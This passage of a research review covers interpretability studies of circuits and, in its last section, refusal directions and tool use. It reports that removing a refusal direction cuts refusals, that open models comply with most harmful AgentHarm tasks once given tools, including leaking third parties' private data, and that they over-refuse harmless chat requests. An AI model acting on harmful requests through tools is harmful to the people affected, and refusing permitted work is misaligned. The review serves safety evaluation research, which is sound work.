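In the model Gemma-2-2b, position controlled the answer at the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. There the positional signal became blurred and often pointed to a neighbouring group, while the other two mechanisms gave sharper signals. The lexical mechanism mattered most when the question asked for the last item in a group, and the reflexive mechanism when it asked for the first. The researchers combined all three in a formula that gives each group i a score:

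score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex · [i = l] + w_ref · [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms pick out. N is a bell curve centred on p, and its width σ depends on where p is in the list. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The weights w set the strength of each signal, and the lexical and reflexive weights also vary along the list.

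After fitting, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. A version that used only an exact position scored 0.44, slightly worse than giving every group the same probability.

The pattern held across nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, two of which the researchers tested on all ten of their tasks. But the pattern changed as they added filler text between the groups. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal almost disappeared in the first half of the list, except for the first group.

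The positional account described the model's behavior well on short lists but poorly on longer ones, although the task and the weights stayed the same. All three mechanisms remain available, and only their influence varies. That variation is still large enough to matter for circuits, since Rai and colleagues found that circuits for different list positions explain each other less well the further apart the positions are.

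### A sound mechanism that loses out

Adding contributions together can also produce errors, if unreliable mechanisms contribute more than reliable ones. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, studied this in a simple coding task. Given a line such as "print(str(str(245", a model has to supply the right number of closing parentheses, in this case three. The models in the study have a separate token for each run of one to four closing parentheses, so each answer is a single choice. Accuracy could collapse when the number of parentheses rose by one:

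| Model | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 100% | 100% | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 99% | 100% | 98% | 87% |

Rai and colleagues checked whether each attention head's contribution, by itself, ranked the right token above the other three. Most of the accurate heads were accurate for only one number of parentheses, but a few were accurate for more. One head in CodeLlama-7b was right almost every time for all four numbers, which made it more accurate than the whole model. Components also tended to promote wrong tokens along with the right one.

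If the model already had a sound mechanism and other components were outweighing it, strengthening that mechanism should correct the errors. The researchers ranked the heads by reliability and multiplied the outputs of the best ones by a factor between 1.1 and 2.0, leaving the unreliable components unchanged. In GPT-2 XL, strengthening ten heads raised accuracy on three and four parentheses from 0% to about 100%. Strengthening up to 60 heads was enough for every model and every number of parentheses, except for GPT-2 Small on four.

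In GPT-2 Medium, strengthening ten reliable heads gave about 100% accuracy on four parentheses, but also strengthening five heads that help with earlier steps of the task reduced accuracy to 4%. In Pythia-6.9b, strengthening either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads was enough to fix the errors, so the model had more than one sound mechanism.

This is strong evidence that the models already contained the information needed for the right answer. It is weaker evidence about what caused the errors, because the researchers didn't remove the faulty components to see whether the errors went away. They also acknowledge that their artificial prompts may make the method look more effective than it is.

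The result makes both failures and successes harder to interpret. A modest change to ten heads was enough to make GPT-2 XL succeed, so its original score of 0% didn't show that it was incapable of the task. On two parentheses, narrow mechanisms can support the same right answer as a generally reliable one, but on three the mechanisms no longer agreed. The model's perfect score on two therefore didn't show that a generally reliable mechanism was producing its answers.

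### Plausibility and grammar in nested sentences

Changes in a model's strategy are harder to identify from its outputs alone. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tests whether models use grammar to work out who did what in a sentence or rely on what usually happens. Its benchmark, CenterBench, has 9,720 questions about 360 sentences with nested clauses. "The cat that the dog chased meowed" has a nesting depth of 1, and "The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed" has a depth of 2. The deepest sentences, at depth 6, have seven nouns and seven verbs.

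Half the sentences describe plausible events. The other half have the same structures but pair each noun with an action typical of another, as in "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail". Grammar determines the answers in both versions, so a model that relied on grammar alone should do equally well on both. The match is imperfect because the two versions use different words, and some implausible sentences contain unusual verbs such as "lane-split past".

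Madhusudan and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, running the last two with extended reasoning both on and off. Newer models have replaced all of these 2025 systems, so the scores don't indicate what current models can do.

Without extended reasoning, the models' average accuracy was similar on plausible and implausible sentences at depths 1 and 2. From depth 3, they did better on average on the plausible ones, and the gap widened to just over 9 points at depth 6. On the easiest questions, the gap widened much more for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At depth 1, it scored 99.2% on plausible sentences and 95.4% on implausible ones. At depth 6, it scored 80.9% and 43.0%.

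Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had the paper's largest median gap, 26.8 points. This is the median of 36 gaps, one for each combination of six depths and six types of question, so it doesn't measure the difference in overall accuracy. The medians were 22.6 points for Gemini and 14.6 for DeepSeek.

Madhusudan and colleagues interpret the widening gap as a shift from analysing structure to relying on meaning. Their results suggest this shift, but they didn't observe it inside a model. A model could instead add a grammar signal to a plausibility signal at every depth, much as the models in the factual recall study add several signals. If the grammar signal became less reliable in deeper sentences while the plausibility signal stayed the same, plausibility would decide more of the answers and the gap would widen. Distinguishing these explanations would require interventions like those of Gur-Arieh and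 colleagues.

Whether plausibility helped depended on the question. For "What did X do?", average accuracy was 78.8% on plausible sentences and 51.2% on implausible ones. But for questions about the consequence of someone's involvement, accuracy was lower on plausible sentences (14.8%) than on implausible ones (20.4%). Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that familiar associations led the models to a likely-sounding answer and away from the chain of events in the sentence. The models mostly failed at these consequence questions on both kinds of sentence.

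With extended reasoning, Claude nearly closed the gap between plausible and implausible sentences on the easiest questions at depth 6, scoring 94.6% and 91.9% respectively. But reasoning helped Gemini and DeepSeek more on plausible sentences than on implausible ones, so it did not consistently make models less dependent on plausibility.

The researchers also ran a pilot with 24 people, using eight sentences, one plausible and one implausible at each depth from 1 to 4. People did equally well on both versions at depth 1, better on the plausible version at depths 2 and 4, and better on the implausible version at depth 3. Their accuracy on plausible sentences fell from 83% at depth 1 to 39% at depth 3, then rose to 72% at depth 4. But each figure comes from three people answering six questions about a single sentence, so the variation may reflect the particular sentences and participants more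 than any difference between how people and models read.

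## Whether a circuit found on some inputs explains others

A circuit found on one set of prompts may explain little about the model's behaviour on another set, even for the same task. Models can combine several mechanisms, and how much they rely on each can change with the input, as it does with arithmetic and long lists. Researchers usually find a circuit using a few hundred prompts for one task, but they often describe it as the model's mechanism for that task.

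### How researchers score a circuit

Researchers often calculate a circuit's faithfulness with a formula that Rai and colleagues also use in their study of circuit discovery:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the model's score for the right token minus its score for a wrong one, averaged over the test prompts. G is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. Ablating a connection means replacing its value with the value it would have on a different prompt, such as an IOI sentence in which no name repeats.

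Suppose the right answer outscores the wrong one by 5 points in the full model, 4.2 in the circuit and 1 in the fully ablated model. The faithfulness is then (4.2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.8. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit's margin equals the full model's, and 0 means that it equals the fully ablated model's. Faithfulness can also be above 1 or below 0.

A search method scores each connection by how much the result would change without it, then averages the scores over the dataset. Exact scores require a separate run of the model for each connection, and Llama-3.1-8B has about a million. Most researchers therefore estimate the scores from gradients, which takes only a few runs. They then keep the highest-ranked connections, often just enough to reach a faithfulness of 0.8.

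Averaging a connection's importance over examples is harmless if the model uses the same mechanism on all of them, but it can hide a mechanism the model uses on only a few. Suppose one mechanism handles only 5% of the examples. A connection with an importance of 1 on those examples and 0 on the rest averages 0.05, so it ranks below a connection with an importance of 0.1 on every example. The search may leave out the first connection, and the overall score may barely drop. If all examples count equally, a circuit that reproduces the model perfectly on 95% of them and not at all on the rest still has a faithfulness of about 0.95.

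Scoring each example separately would expose such gaps, but it can also raise false alarms. The formula divides by the full model's effect, so the score can be extreme when that effect is small. If the full model's effect is 0.1 and the circuit's is 0.4, the faithfulness is 4, although the two differ by only 0.3. If the full model's effect is 5 and the circuit's is 4.7, the difference is the same but the faithfulness is 0.94. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that very poor scores on individual examples often arise this way rather than from a fault in the circuit.

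### One circuit for two tasks

Rai and colleagues tested what a search returns when the examples use different mechanisms. They chose four tasks: IOI, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and entity binding, which asks what goes with what. For example, an entity-binding prompt might put a key in box D and a rose in box C, then ask what box D contains. They found a circuit for each task by itself, always keeping the top 5% of connections. Then they replaced half of one task's 600 examples with examples of another task and searched again. In Llama-3.1-8B, addition and entity binding gave these scores:

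| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half and half | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither task's own circuit explained the other task, but the mixed circuit explained both. Of its connections, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. The search had combined two largely different mechanisms in one circuit. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit and its scores could easily mistake it for a single general mechanism.

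The researchers found the same pattern in all ten pairs of tasks they tried across three models. When they estimated the scores more crudely, it appeared in seven of nine pairs. One exception was this same mixture of addition and entity binding, where the circuit scored 0.71 on addition and 0.08 on entity binding, so it mostly captured addition. In GPT-2 small, where they had enough compute to ablate every connection directly, a mixture of IOI and sequence completion again produced a circuit that worked on both. Merging can therefore happen without affecting the faithfulness score, but it doesn't happen in every mixture.

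How faithful a circuit is on a task also depends on what proportion of the examples used to find it came from that task. In GPT-2 small, a circuit found only on sequences did worse on indirect object identification (IOI) than the fully ablated model. When IOI made up 30% of the examples, a circuit found on the mixture was 88% as faithful on IOI as one found on IOI alone, and at 40% it was equally faithful.

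### Variants of one task

Researchers are more likely to use a dataset for a single task that involves several mechanisms than to deliberately mix addition with entity binding and call it one task. Rai and colleagues therefore made 32 variants of their four tasks, each of which changed one thing but kept the rule for the right answer. For example, some IOI variants added a third person, changed the order of the names, or replaced the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". Some addition variants wrote the sum out in words.

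They found a separate circuit for each variant and ran transfer tests between variants of the same task. To see whether variant A's circuit carries over to variant B, they compared its faithfulness on B's test prompts with that of B's own circuit. They also estimated how much B's own score, and A's, would vary if they drew the test prompts again. They counted a transfer as failed only if the shortfall was larger than this variation, which was typically about 6 percentage points. Each of the 136 pairs could then transfer in both directions, in one or in neither:

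| Task | Both directions | One direction | Neither direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In about two thirds of the pairs, the circuit found on at least one variant failed on the other. The result depended on the task. In the sequence task, no change to the inputs made a difference. Most of the failures were in entity binding, which also had most of the pairs.

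One set of entity-binding prompts listed eight objects in eight boxes and varied which object the question asked about. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. This difference was not visible in the model's accuracy, which was 96% for the first object, 98% for the fourth and 99% for the seventh. The decline in faithfulness fits the finding of Gur-Arieh and colleagues that models rely on position to different degrees in different parts of a list.

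Transfer in only one direction is hard to interpret. The circuit for one variant may contain everything the other needs plus something extra, or the two variants may use different mechanisms that share some parts. Rai and colleagues treat only the seven pairs that failed in both directions as strong evidence of different mechanisms. They also propose grouping examples before searching for circuits, so that the search doesn't average different mechanisms together.

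The circuit a model uses can depend as much on a prompt's wording as on its difficulty. Wu and colleagues studied subject–verb agreement, in which a model has to follow "The book on the table" with a singular verb. They took 1,000 sentences built from several templates and found a circuit in GPT-2 small for each one. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits shared many connections within a group but almost none across groups. Circuits also depended on the template in two other tasks, one of them indirect object identification (IOI), and in a second small model, Pythia-160M.

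Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be out of reach because the task can be phrased in unlimited ways. They also trained models to use fewer connections, which might have forced them to rely on a single circuit for all templates, but found no strong evidence that this solved the problem. Their comparison of templates measures which connections the circuits share, but doesn't show whether a circuit from one group would work on sentences from the other.

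### The model's mistakes

The inputs a model gets wrong may be the most important group of inputs for safety. A circuit that explains only correct answers would not help an evaluator understand why the model sometimes fails. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) therefore scored circuits separately on prompts the model got right and prompts it got wrong. When the model was wrong, the circuit had to give the same wrong answer.

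They began with IOI in GPT-2 small, which chose the wrong name on only 884 of 100,000 prompts. They tested the circuit that Wang and colleagues built by hand and three types of circuit that automated methods found. With mean ablation, the circuits gave the same answer as the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. Each prompt has only two candidate names, so the circuits gave the right answer on the rest of the model's errors.

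Ordinary scores barely reflect a circuit's failure to reproduce the model's errors, because those errors are rare. The hand-built circuit reproduced 99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 15.2% of its errors, yet its faithfulness was 0.956 and its overall agreement with the model was almost 99%.

One possible reason for the gap is that the search data contained too few errors, but the gap persisted in data where errors were common. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, the model Gemma-2-2b answered 38% of the search examples incorrectly. A circuit with 1% of the connections reproduced only 54.4% of the model's wrong answers on new questions, compared with 80.3% of its correct ones. In a separate IOI experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the weight in the search. This raised the circuit's agreement with the model on errors from 9.3% to 37.0%, but reduced agreement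 on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

Another possibility is that the errors were close calls. If the model prefers the wrong answer by a tiny margin, a small inaccuracy in the circuit can reverse the choice. To test this, the researchers paired each error with a correct answer that the model had chosen by a similar margin. On the science questions, several of the gaps shrank. For one Llama-3.1-8B circuit, agreement on correct answers was 80.0% overall but only 46.7% on the paired ones, lower than the 54.9% agreement on errors. On IOI, a large gap remained, with the hand-built circuit reproducing 94.9% of the paired correct answers and 14.8% of the errors. Narrow margins explain much of the problem in some settings but not in IOI.

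The size of the gap also depended on the ablation method and the task. One automated IOI circuit reproduced 51.4% of the errors when the researchers replaced activations with those from another prompt instead of an average. In a second task, where a small model completes a Python function's documentation by naming the next argument, one circuit reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct answers. Although that circuit isn't especially faithful, it shows that circuits don't always reproduce correct answers better than errors.

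Zhang and colleagues then searched the model's attention heads for outputs missing from the hand-built IOI circuit that would make it reproduce more of the model's errors. They added 63, each from a particular head at a particular position in the prompt. On 26,000 new prompts, the circuit's agreement with the model rose from 14.2% to 75.1% on errors and fell from 99.3% to 98.9% on correct answers. With random additions of similar size, agreement on errors reached a median of 29.3% and a maximum of 41.3%. Biasing the circuit towards the repeated name, which is always the wrong answer, reached 20.4% with the same drop in agreement on correct answers. The added outputs therefore contained information about which prompts the model would get wrong.

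Much of that information concerned the object in the sentence. GPT-2 small completes "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" with "Courtney" instead of "Sara". The added heads change how the S-Inhibition heads read the repeated name, and the Name Mover heads then copy the wrong name. When the researchers patched only this changed signal into the original circuit, it reproduced 120 of the 137 errors that adding the heads had introduced. In another test, they replaced what the added heads read from the object position with what those heads would have read from the word "snack". This restored the right answer on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they also held the S-Inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared, which means that much of the object's influence passes through these heads.

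These errors are not good evidence that the model switches mechanisms, because the Name Movers still copy whichever name they attend to. They also receive inputs that the original circuit omits, and these can direct them to the wrong name. An evaluator with only that circuit would understand how the model usually finds the recipient but could not predict most of its failures. The detailed study covers only one circuit in a small, old model, so this cause may not apply elsewhere.

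An earlier study, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), also linked the IOI circuit's failures to the object. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for the inputs on which a circuit's output differed most from the full model's. They tested circuits for three tasks on a million combinations each, pairing each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 others that supplied the replacement activations. They measured the difference by KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. For IOI, the average was 5.2 and the maximum was 14.6. Many of the worst cases involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in such sentences.

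The circuit for documenting Python functions also failed badly on some ordinary inputs. Seven of its ten worst cases used replacement activations from the same prompt, which had an argument called "file". With those replacements, the circuit tended to predict "file" even when the original function had no such argument. This suggests that components outside the circuit affect the task, and it shows that a circuit's score can depend heavily on the prompt that supplies the replacements. The third circuit, which completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to 17" with a later year, did much better. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the model's.

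### Circuits that differ only in appearance

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports circuits that look different but do the same thing, along with several tests to rule out other explanations. It is the strongest evidence against reading the earlier results as a sign that models use a different mechanism for almost every kind of prompt.

The main task was copying. A prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model has to output the target. The researchers divided words into four bands by how often they occur in the models' training data. In four conditions, each prompt used words from a single band, and in a fifth, the prompts drew on all four bands. The copying rule is the same however rare the words are, so there was no obvious reason for the mechanism to change. The researchers searched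 for a circuit three times per condition, with new words each time, in each of five Pythia models ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This gave 75 circuits.

The circuits looked specialised. The researchers measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections they share by the number that appear in either. In Pythia-1.4b, overlap averaged 0.385 for circuits from the same band and 0.366 for circuits from different bands. The gap was small but statistically reliable in all five models. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words also had more connections than circuits for common ones.

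But searches in the same band also gave very different results. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three searches. Someone who ran one search for rare words and one for common words would have found two very different circuits, and most of the difference would have been unrelated to how rare the words were.

#### Transfer between frequency bands

To find out whether the differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues separated the connections that appeared in all five conditions, the core, from those that appeared in only one. They added one band's own connections to the core and measured how much accuracy improved on that band and on the others. They then calculated

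transfer efficiency = average improvement on the other conditions / improvement on the same condition

If a band's own connections helped only on that band, the ratio would be close to 0. In Pythia-1.4b, accuracy improved by 0.756 on the same band and 0.733 on the others, a ratio of 0.97. Across the five models, the ratio ranged from 0.81 to 0.97. Random connections barely improved accuracy, and a band's own connections didn't improve it without the core.

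The researchers also built a circuit from connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions. This closed at least 99% of the gap between the core and the full circuits in every model except the smallest, which was poor at the task. They attribute this to redundant paths in the models. If either of two paths is enough, the search can drop one of them, and a slight change in the input can affect which one it drops.

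Circuits for rare words worked better on common words than circuits for common words did on rare words. In Pythia-1.4b, the accuracies were 92.1% and 71.7%, respectively. The researchers attribute the difference to size, since the larger rare-word circuits contained most of the connections in the common-word circuits. Circuit size could also explain other one-way transfers, but it can't fully explain the 86 that Rai and colleagues found, because they gave all their circuits the same share of the model's connections.

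#### Swapping activations

A second test, an interchange intervention, used the full model instead of the circuits. The researchers copied the model's activation at the final position on a prompt from one band into its run on a prompt from another. If the two bands represent the answer differently, the copied activation should control the output less reliably. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied activation at least 94% of the time, with almost no difference between prompts from the same band and prompts from different bands.

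The test worked best late in the model, for example at layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410m. By then the activation may already contain the answer. The result shows that rare and common words end up in an interchangeable form, but it is weaker evidence that the model finds them the same way.

#### Checking that the tests can find a difference

A negative result means little if the method would have missed a real difference, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models on a task with two known rules. A cue at the start of the prompt indicates which rule to use. One rule requires the model to find an earlier occurrence of a given token and copy the token that followed it. The other requires the model to ignore the rest of the prompt and recall the answer from a table it memorised during training.

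Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of those, ablating the attention heads in the later layers damaged copying but left the memorised rule intact, while ablating the rest of those layers did the opposite. So before searching for any circuits, the researchers knew that the two rules depended on different components.

The method detected the difference in these six models. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. Same-rule circuits also worked almost perfectly on each other's prompts, whereas adding one rule's own connections did not help with the other rule (transfer efficiency −0.06).

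Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the main transfer analysis on subject–verb agreement. Circuits from different bands again differed in their connections, but transfer efficiency was between 0.94 and 0.99. Circuits for rarer words were no longer consistently larger, and the transfer asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

#### Limits of the result

The study covers one family of fairly small models, two tasks and one kind of variation. The transfer test could reliably detect only advantages of at least about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points. It also doesn't distinguish between positions in the prompt, so it could miss a mechanism that uses the same connections at different positions. The method detected a difference that the researchers built into the two-rule models, but mechanisms in a large pretrained model may be harder to separate.

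The circuits were interchangeable across word-frequency bands, but the processing differed in one way. The models settled on their final answer in later layers when the words were rare, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify.

These results are consistent with those of Rai and colleagues. Sequence completion is also a copying task, and all nine of its pairs transferred in both directions. The failures came mainly from changes to the structure of IOI and entity-binding prompts, which Bayat Makou and colleagues didn't study. Wu and colleagues' two groups of templates are harder to classify. Their circuits have almost no overlap, a much larger difference than the frequency bands produced, but only a transfer test could show whether the two groups of circuits do different things.

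### Circuit stability

If a model applies one general method, its circuit should stay much the same as the problems change. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, turns this idea into a measurement. Instead of choosing which connections belong to a circuit, Sun scores every connection by how much the model's error increases without it:

c(e) = average of [error without connection e − normal error]

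Sun calls the full list of scores a soft circuit. To compare two kinds of problem, he ranks the connections by their scores on each and calculates the correlation between the rankings. A model is stable on a task if the average correlation between different kinds of problem in that task is high.

Sun first tried this on addition in Gemma-2-2b, with numbers of one to eight digits. Treating each combination of lengths as a separate kind of problem gave 64 soft circuits. Linking circuits with a correlation of at least 0.6 produced about five families, such as sums of two equally long numbers and sums in which the first number was longer. The model's accuracy also differed between families. In some cases, it differed by more than 20% between adding a long number to a short one and adding the same numbers in the opposite order, although the two should be equally difficult.

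The number of families depends on the cutoff. At 0.4 there was only one, and at values close to 1 almost every combination of lengths was its own family. The five families therefore describe the pattern usefully, but they don't show that the model has exactly five methods of addition. Nikankin and colleagues found that many overlapping rules contribute to each sum, which also suggests that there may be no sharp boundaries between families.

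Sun's second experiment shows that a change of circuit can be good or bad. Adding parentheses to a logical expression that contains only "not", "True" and "False" doesn't change its value. But doing so changed the soft circuit in phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and reduced its accuracy by 40%. Adding parentheses to an expression that also contains "and" can change the order of evaluation, so the model may need to process it differently. The soft circuit changed there too, but accuracy held up much better. A change of circuit is therefore a warning only when there is reason to think the same method should work on both kinds of input.

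Sun acknowledges that two different soft circuits may carry out the same algorithm. The experiments show only that circuits and accuracy tend to change together. Still, an evaluator has more reason to investigate a structural difference when accuracy also drops unexpectedly.

### What counts as evidence of different mechanisms

Structural difference between circuits is the weakest evidence of different mechanisms, because two searches on the same kind of prompt can return circuits that share less than half their connections. Overlap is also a poor guide to transfer. In Rai and colleagues' experiment, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions and 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one. The median was lower, at 0.45, for pairs that transferred in neither direction, but an evaluator who measured an overlap of 0.5 couldn't tell which kind of pair it was.

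Shared structure doesn't prove that the mechanism is the same, either, because an attention head can be part of two circuits without doing exactly the same thing in both. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a study in which a head kept its general role in IOI but carried different signals for different templates.

Failed transfer in both directions is stronger evidence of different mechanisms than failure in one direction, because redundancy alone can't easily explain it. Suppose a model has two interchangeable paths, and the search selects one for sentences with names and the other for sentences with letters. The circuits would look different, but each would still work on the other's prompts. If both fail, at least one of them probably lacks something that the other kind of prompt needs. If only one fails, the model could be using the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt, with an extra step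 for one of them.

Even if each circuit fails on the other region's inputs, that result is only as reliable as the circuits. Each circuit should work well on new prompts from its own region, and the two should be similar in size. The shortfall should also be larger than the variation between repeated searches. Rai and colleagues allowed for variation in the test prompts, but Bayat Makou and colleagues' results show that the circuits found can also vary a great deal from one search to the next. They recommend running at least three searches and keeping the connections that appear in most of them. Checking the result with a second ablation method would also help, since Zhang and colleagues found that the choice of method can considerably change how well a circuit agrees with the model.

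The test must also keep only the connections that the search selected. Some researchers keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, which lets information through on paths outside the circuit. In Pythia-1.4b, this raised the accuracy of the core by 0.85. It could make a circuit appear to transfer when it doesn't.

A circuit can also work on two kinds of input when the model uses a different mechanism for each. For example, a circuit found on a mixture of addition and entity binding works on both because it contains both mechanisms. To test whether two input regions share a mechanism, researchers therefore need to find the circuit using inputs from only one of them. Even then, they may not know whether that region itself involves several mechanisms.

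An evaluator can sometimes decide whether a safety claim extends to new inputs without settling whether the model uses a different mechanism on them. Suppose a circuit explains a model's refusals in chat, and the evaluator wants to rely on it when the model uses tools. If the chat circuit fails on prompts with tools, it can't support the claim there, even if a circuit found on prompts with tools also works well in chat.

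## Refusal in conversation and in tool use

Researchers who study refusal usually look for a direction in a model's activations instead of a complete circuit. A direction reveals less about how the model computes whether to refuse, but researchers can easily find one using chat prompts and then test it on prompts that involve tools.

### Refusal directions

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues set the standard method in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). Their refusal direction is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, at one layer and one token position. They claimed that this single direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal. When they removed it from the activations, chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests refused far fewer. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests.

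Gupta and colleagues only partly reproduced this. Of the five models they tested, only Llama-3.1-70B showed both effects, and removing the direction lowered its refusal rate only slightly. In Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-27B, removing it made refusals more common. The choice of layer may partly explain these results, because only one of the five directions passed Arditi and colleagues' check for side effects.

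The difference between the averages is also ambiguous. Models mostly refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so it could reflect either the model recognising harm or the model preparing to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models represent the two separately and that researchers can change one without the other. Rodríguez and colleagues summarise that work as showing that the refusal direction mainly reflects surface signals of refusal, not the model's assessment of harm. A model can therefore recognise that a request is harmful and still comply.

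In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found a related gap in OLMo-3-7B by swapping parts of its activations between matched requests. The model's moral judgments drew on a broad range of moral information, but its refusals responded to little of that information beyond a narrow harm signal. The experiment used one model and 42 pairs of requests. A less thorough comparison suggested that refusal in Llama-3.1-8B draws on more of this information.

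There is also more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed directions for 11 sets of prompts. Some prompts were harmful, while others were incomplete or asked for something the model couldn't do. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In Gemma-2-9b, the similarities were typically between 0.4 and 0.6, and some were close to 0.

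Yet adding any of these directions had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, for harmful and harmless prompts alike. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of refusal. One might lead the model to cite policy, and another to ask for missing information. Joad and colleagues also broke the activations down into smaller features and found that many kinds of refusal share a core set, while other features are specific to certain kinds.

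*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a similar arrangement when comparing refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals for safety. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had a peak similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 across six models and diverged mainly in later layers. Finding two different refusal directions is therefore weak evidence that a model has two ways of deciding whether to refuse.

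### From chat to tool action

Rodríguez and colleagues tested eight open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They used requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks that come with the tools for carrying them out. Each request appeared under five conditions:

1. **Chat:** the model has no tools and has to answer in prose.
2. **Framing:** the system prompt, which sets the model's general instructions, describes an autonomous assistant that should use tools, but there are no tools.
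3. **Tools visible:** the model has the tools, but the system prompt doesn't tell it to use them and the user asks for an answer in prose.
4. **Tools encouraged:** the same as condition 3, except that the system prompt tells the model to use tools when it can.
5. **Action:** the user tells the model to carry out the request with the tools.

The researchers used three wordings of the instruction for each condition and drew eight replies to each prompt. The models refused these percentages of the harmful requests:

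| Model | Chat | Framing | Tools visible | Tools encouraged | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1 | 99.0 | 78.7 | 74.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 81.1 | 73.0 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 55.1 | 39.5 | 9.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 97.4 | 71.5 | 64.2 | 60.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5 | 80.6 | 64.2 | 53.5 | 45.4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 87.1 | 85.0 | 78.0 |
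| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 92.1 | 85.7 | 79.1 | 67.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 98.1 | 88.9 | 82.6 | 79.4 |

Every model refused less often when given tools and an instruction to act than in chat, with drops of 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Refusal rates in chat poorly predicted the size of the drop. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B refused at almost the same rate in chat, but with tools and an instruction to act, Gemma refused eight times as often as Llama.

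Framing alone had little effect, and its two largest effects were increases in refusal. Making the tools visible accounted for 23% to 62% of the total fall in refusal, or 35% to 88% when the system prompt also encouraged their use. In both of these conditions, the user still asked for prose.

Some of the gap may come from measuring refusal differently in the two settings. In chat, another language model judged whether each reply was a refusal, while with tools a program checked whether the model had called the harmful function. The chat rates may also reflect a general reluctance to comply, since the same judge found that the models refused between 23% and 61% of AgentHarm's harmless requests in chat. Missing tools don't fully explain these refusals, because the count excludes replies that only mention a lack of access to tools.

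Two further checks suggest that the fall in refusals isn't specific to this setup. When the models worked on the tasks over several turns, their refusal rates differed from the single-turn rates by an average of 6 points, in no consistent direction. Llama-3.1-8B was the exception, refusing 31.6% of requests over several turns and 7.5% in a single turn. The researchers also built 250 scenarios in which a user asks the model to send someone a third party's private information. Llama-3.1-8B refused 99.6% of these requests in chat and 0.4% with tools. The fall was much smaller in the Gemma-4 models, and in gpt-oss-20b it was not statistically significant.

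Rodríguez and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning modes where they could. A model that reasons before it acts might identify the harm and stop, or it might produce a justification for complying, so these figures may not hold for agents that run with reasoning on.

### Why visible tools matter

In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) investigated which part of an agent's prompt weakens refusal. They computed a refusal direction from chat prompts, then measured how well it separated harmful from harmless requests as they added each part. In Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.927 in chat and 0.933 with a description of the agent's role. It fell to 0.891 with instructions for using tools and to 0.740 with the tool descriptions. It was 0.916 for a chat prompt of similar length, so length didn't cause the drop.

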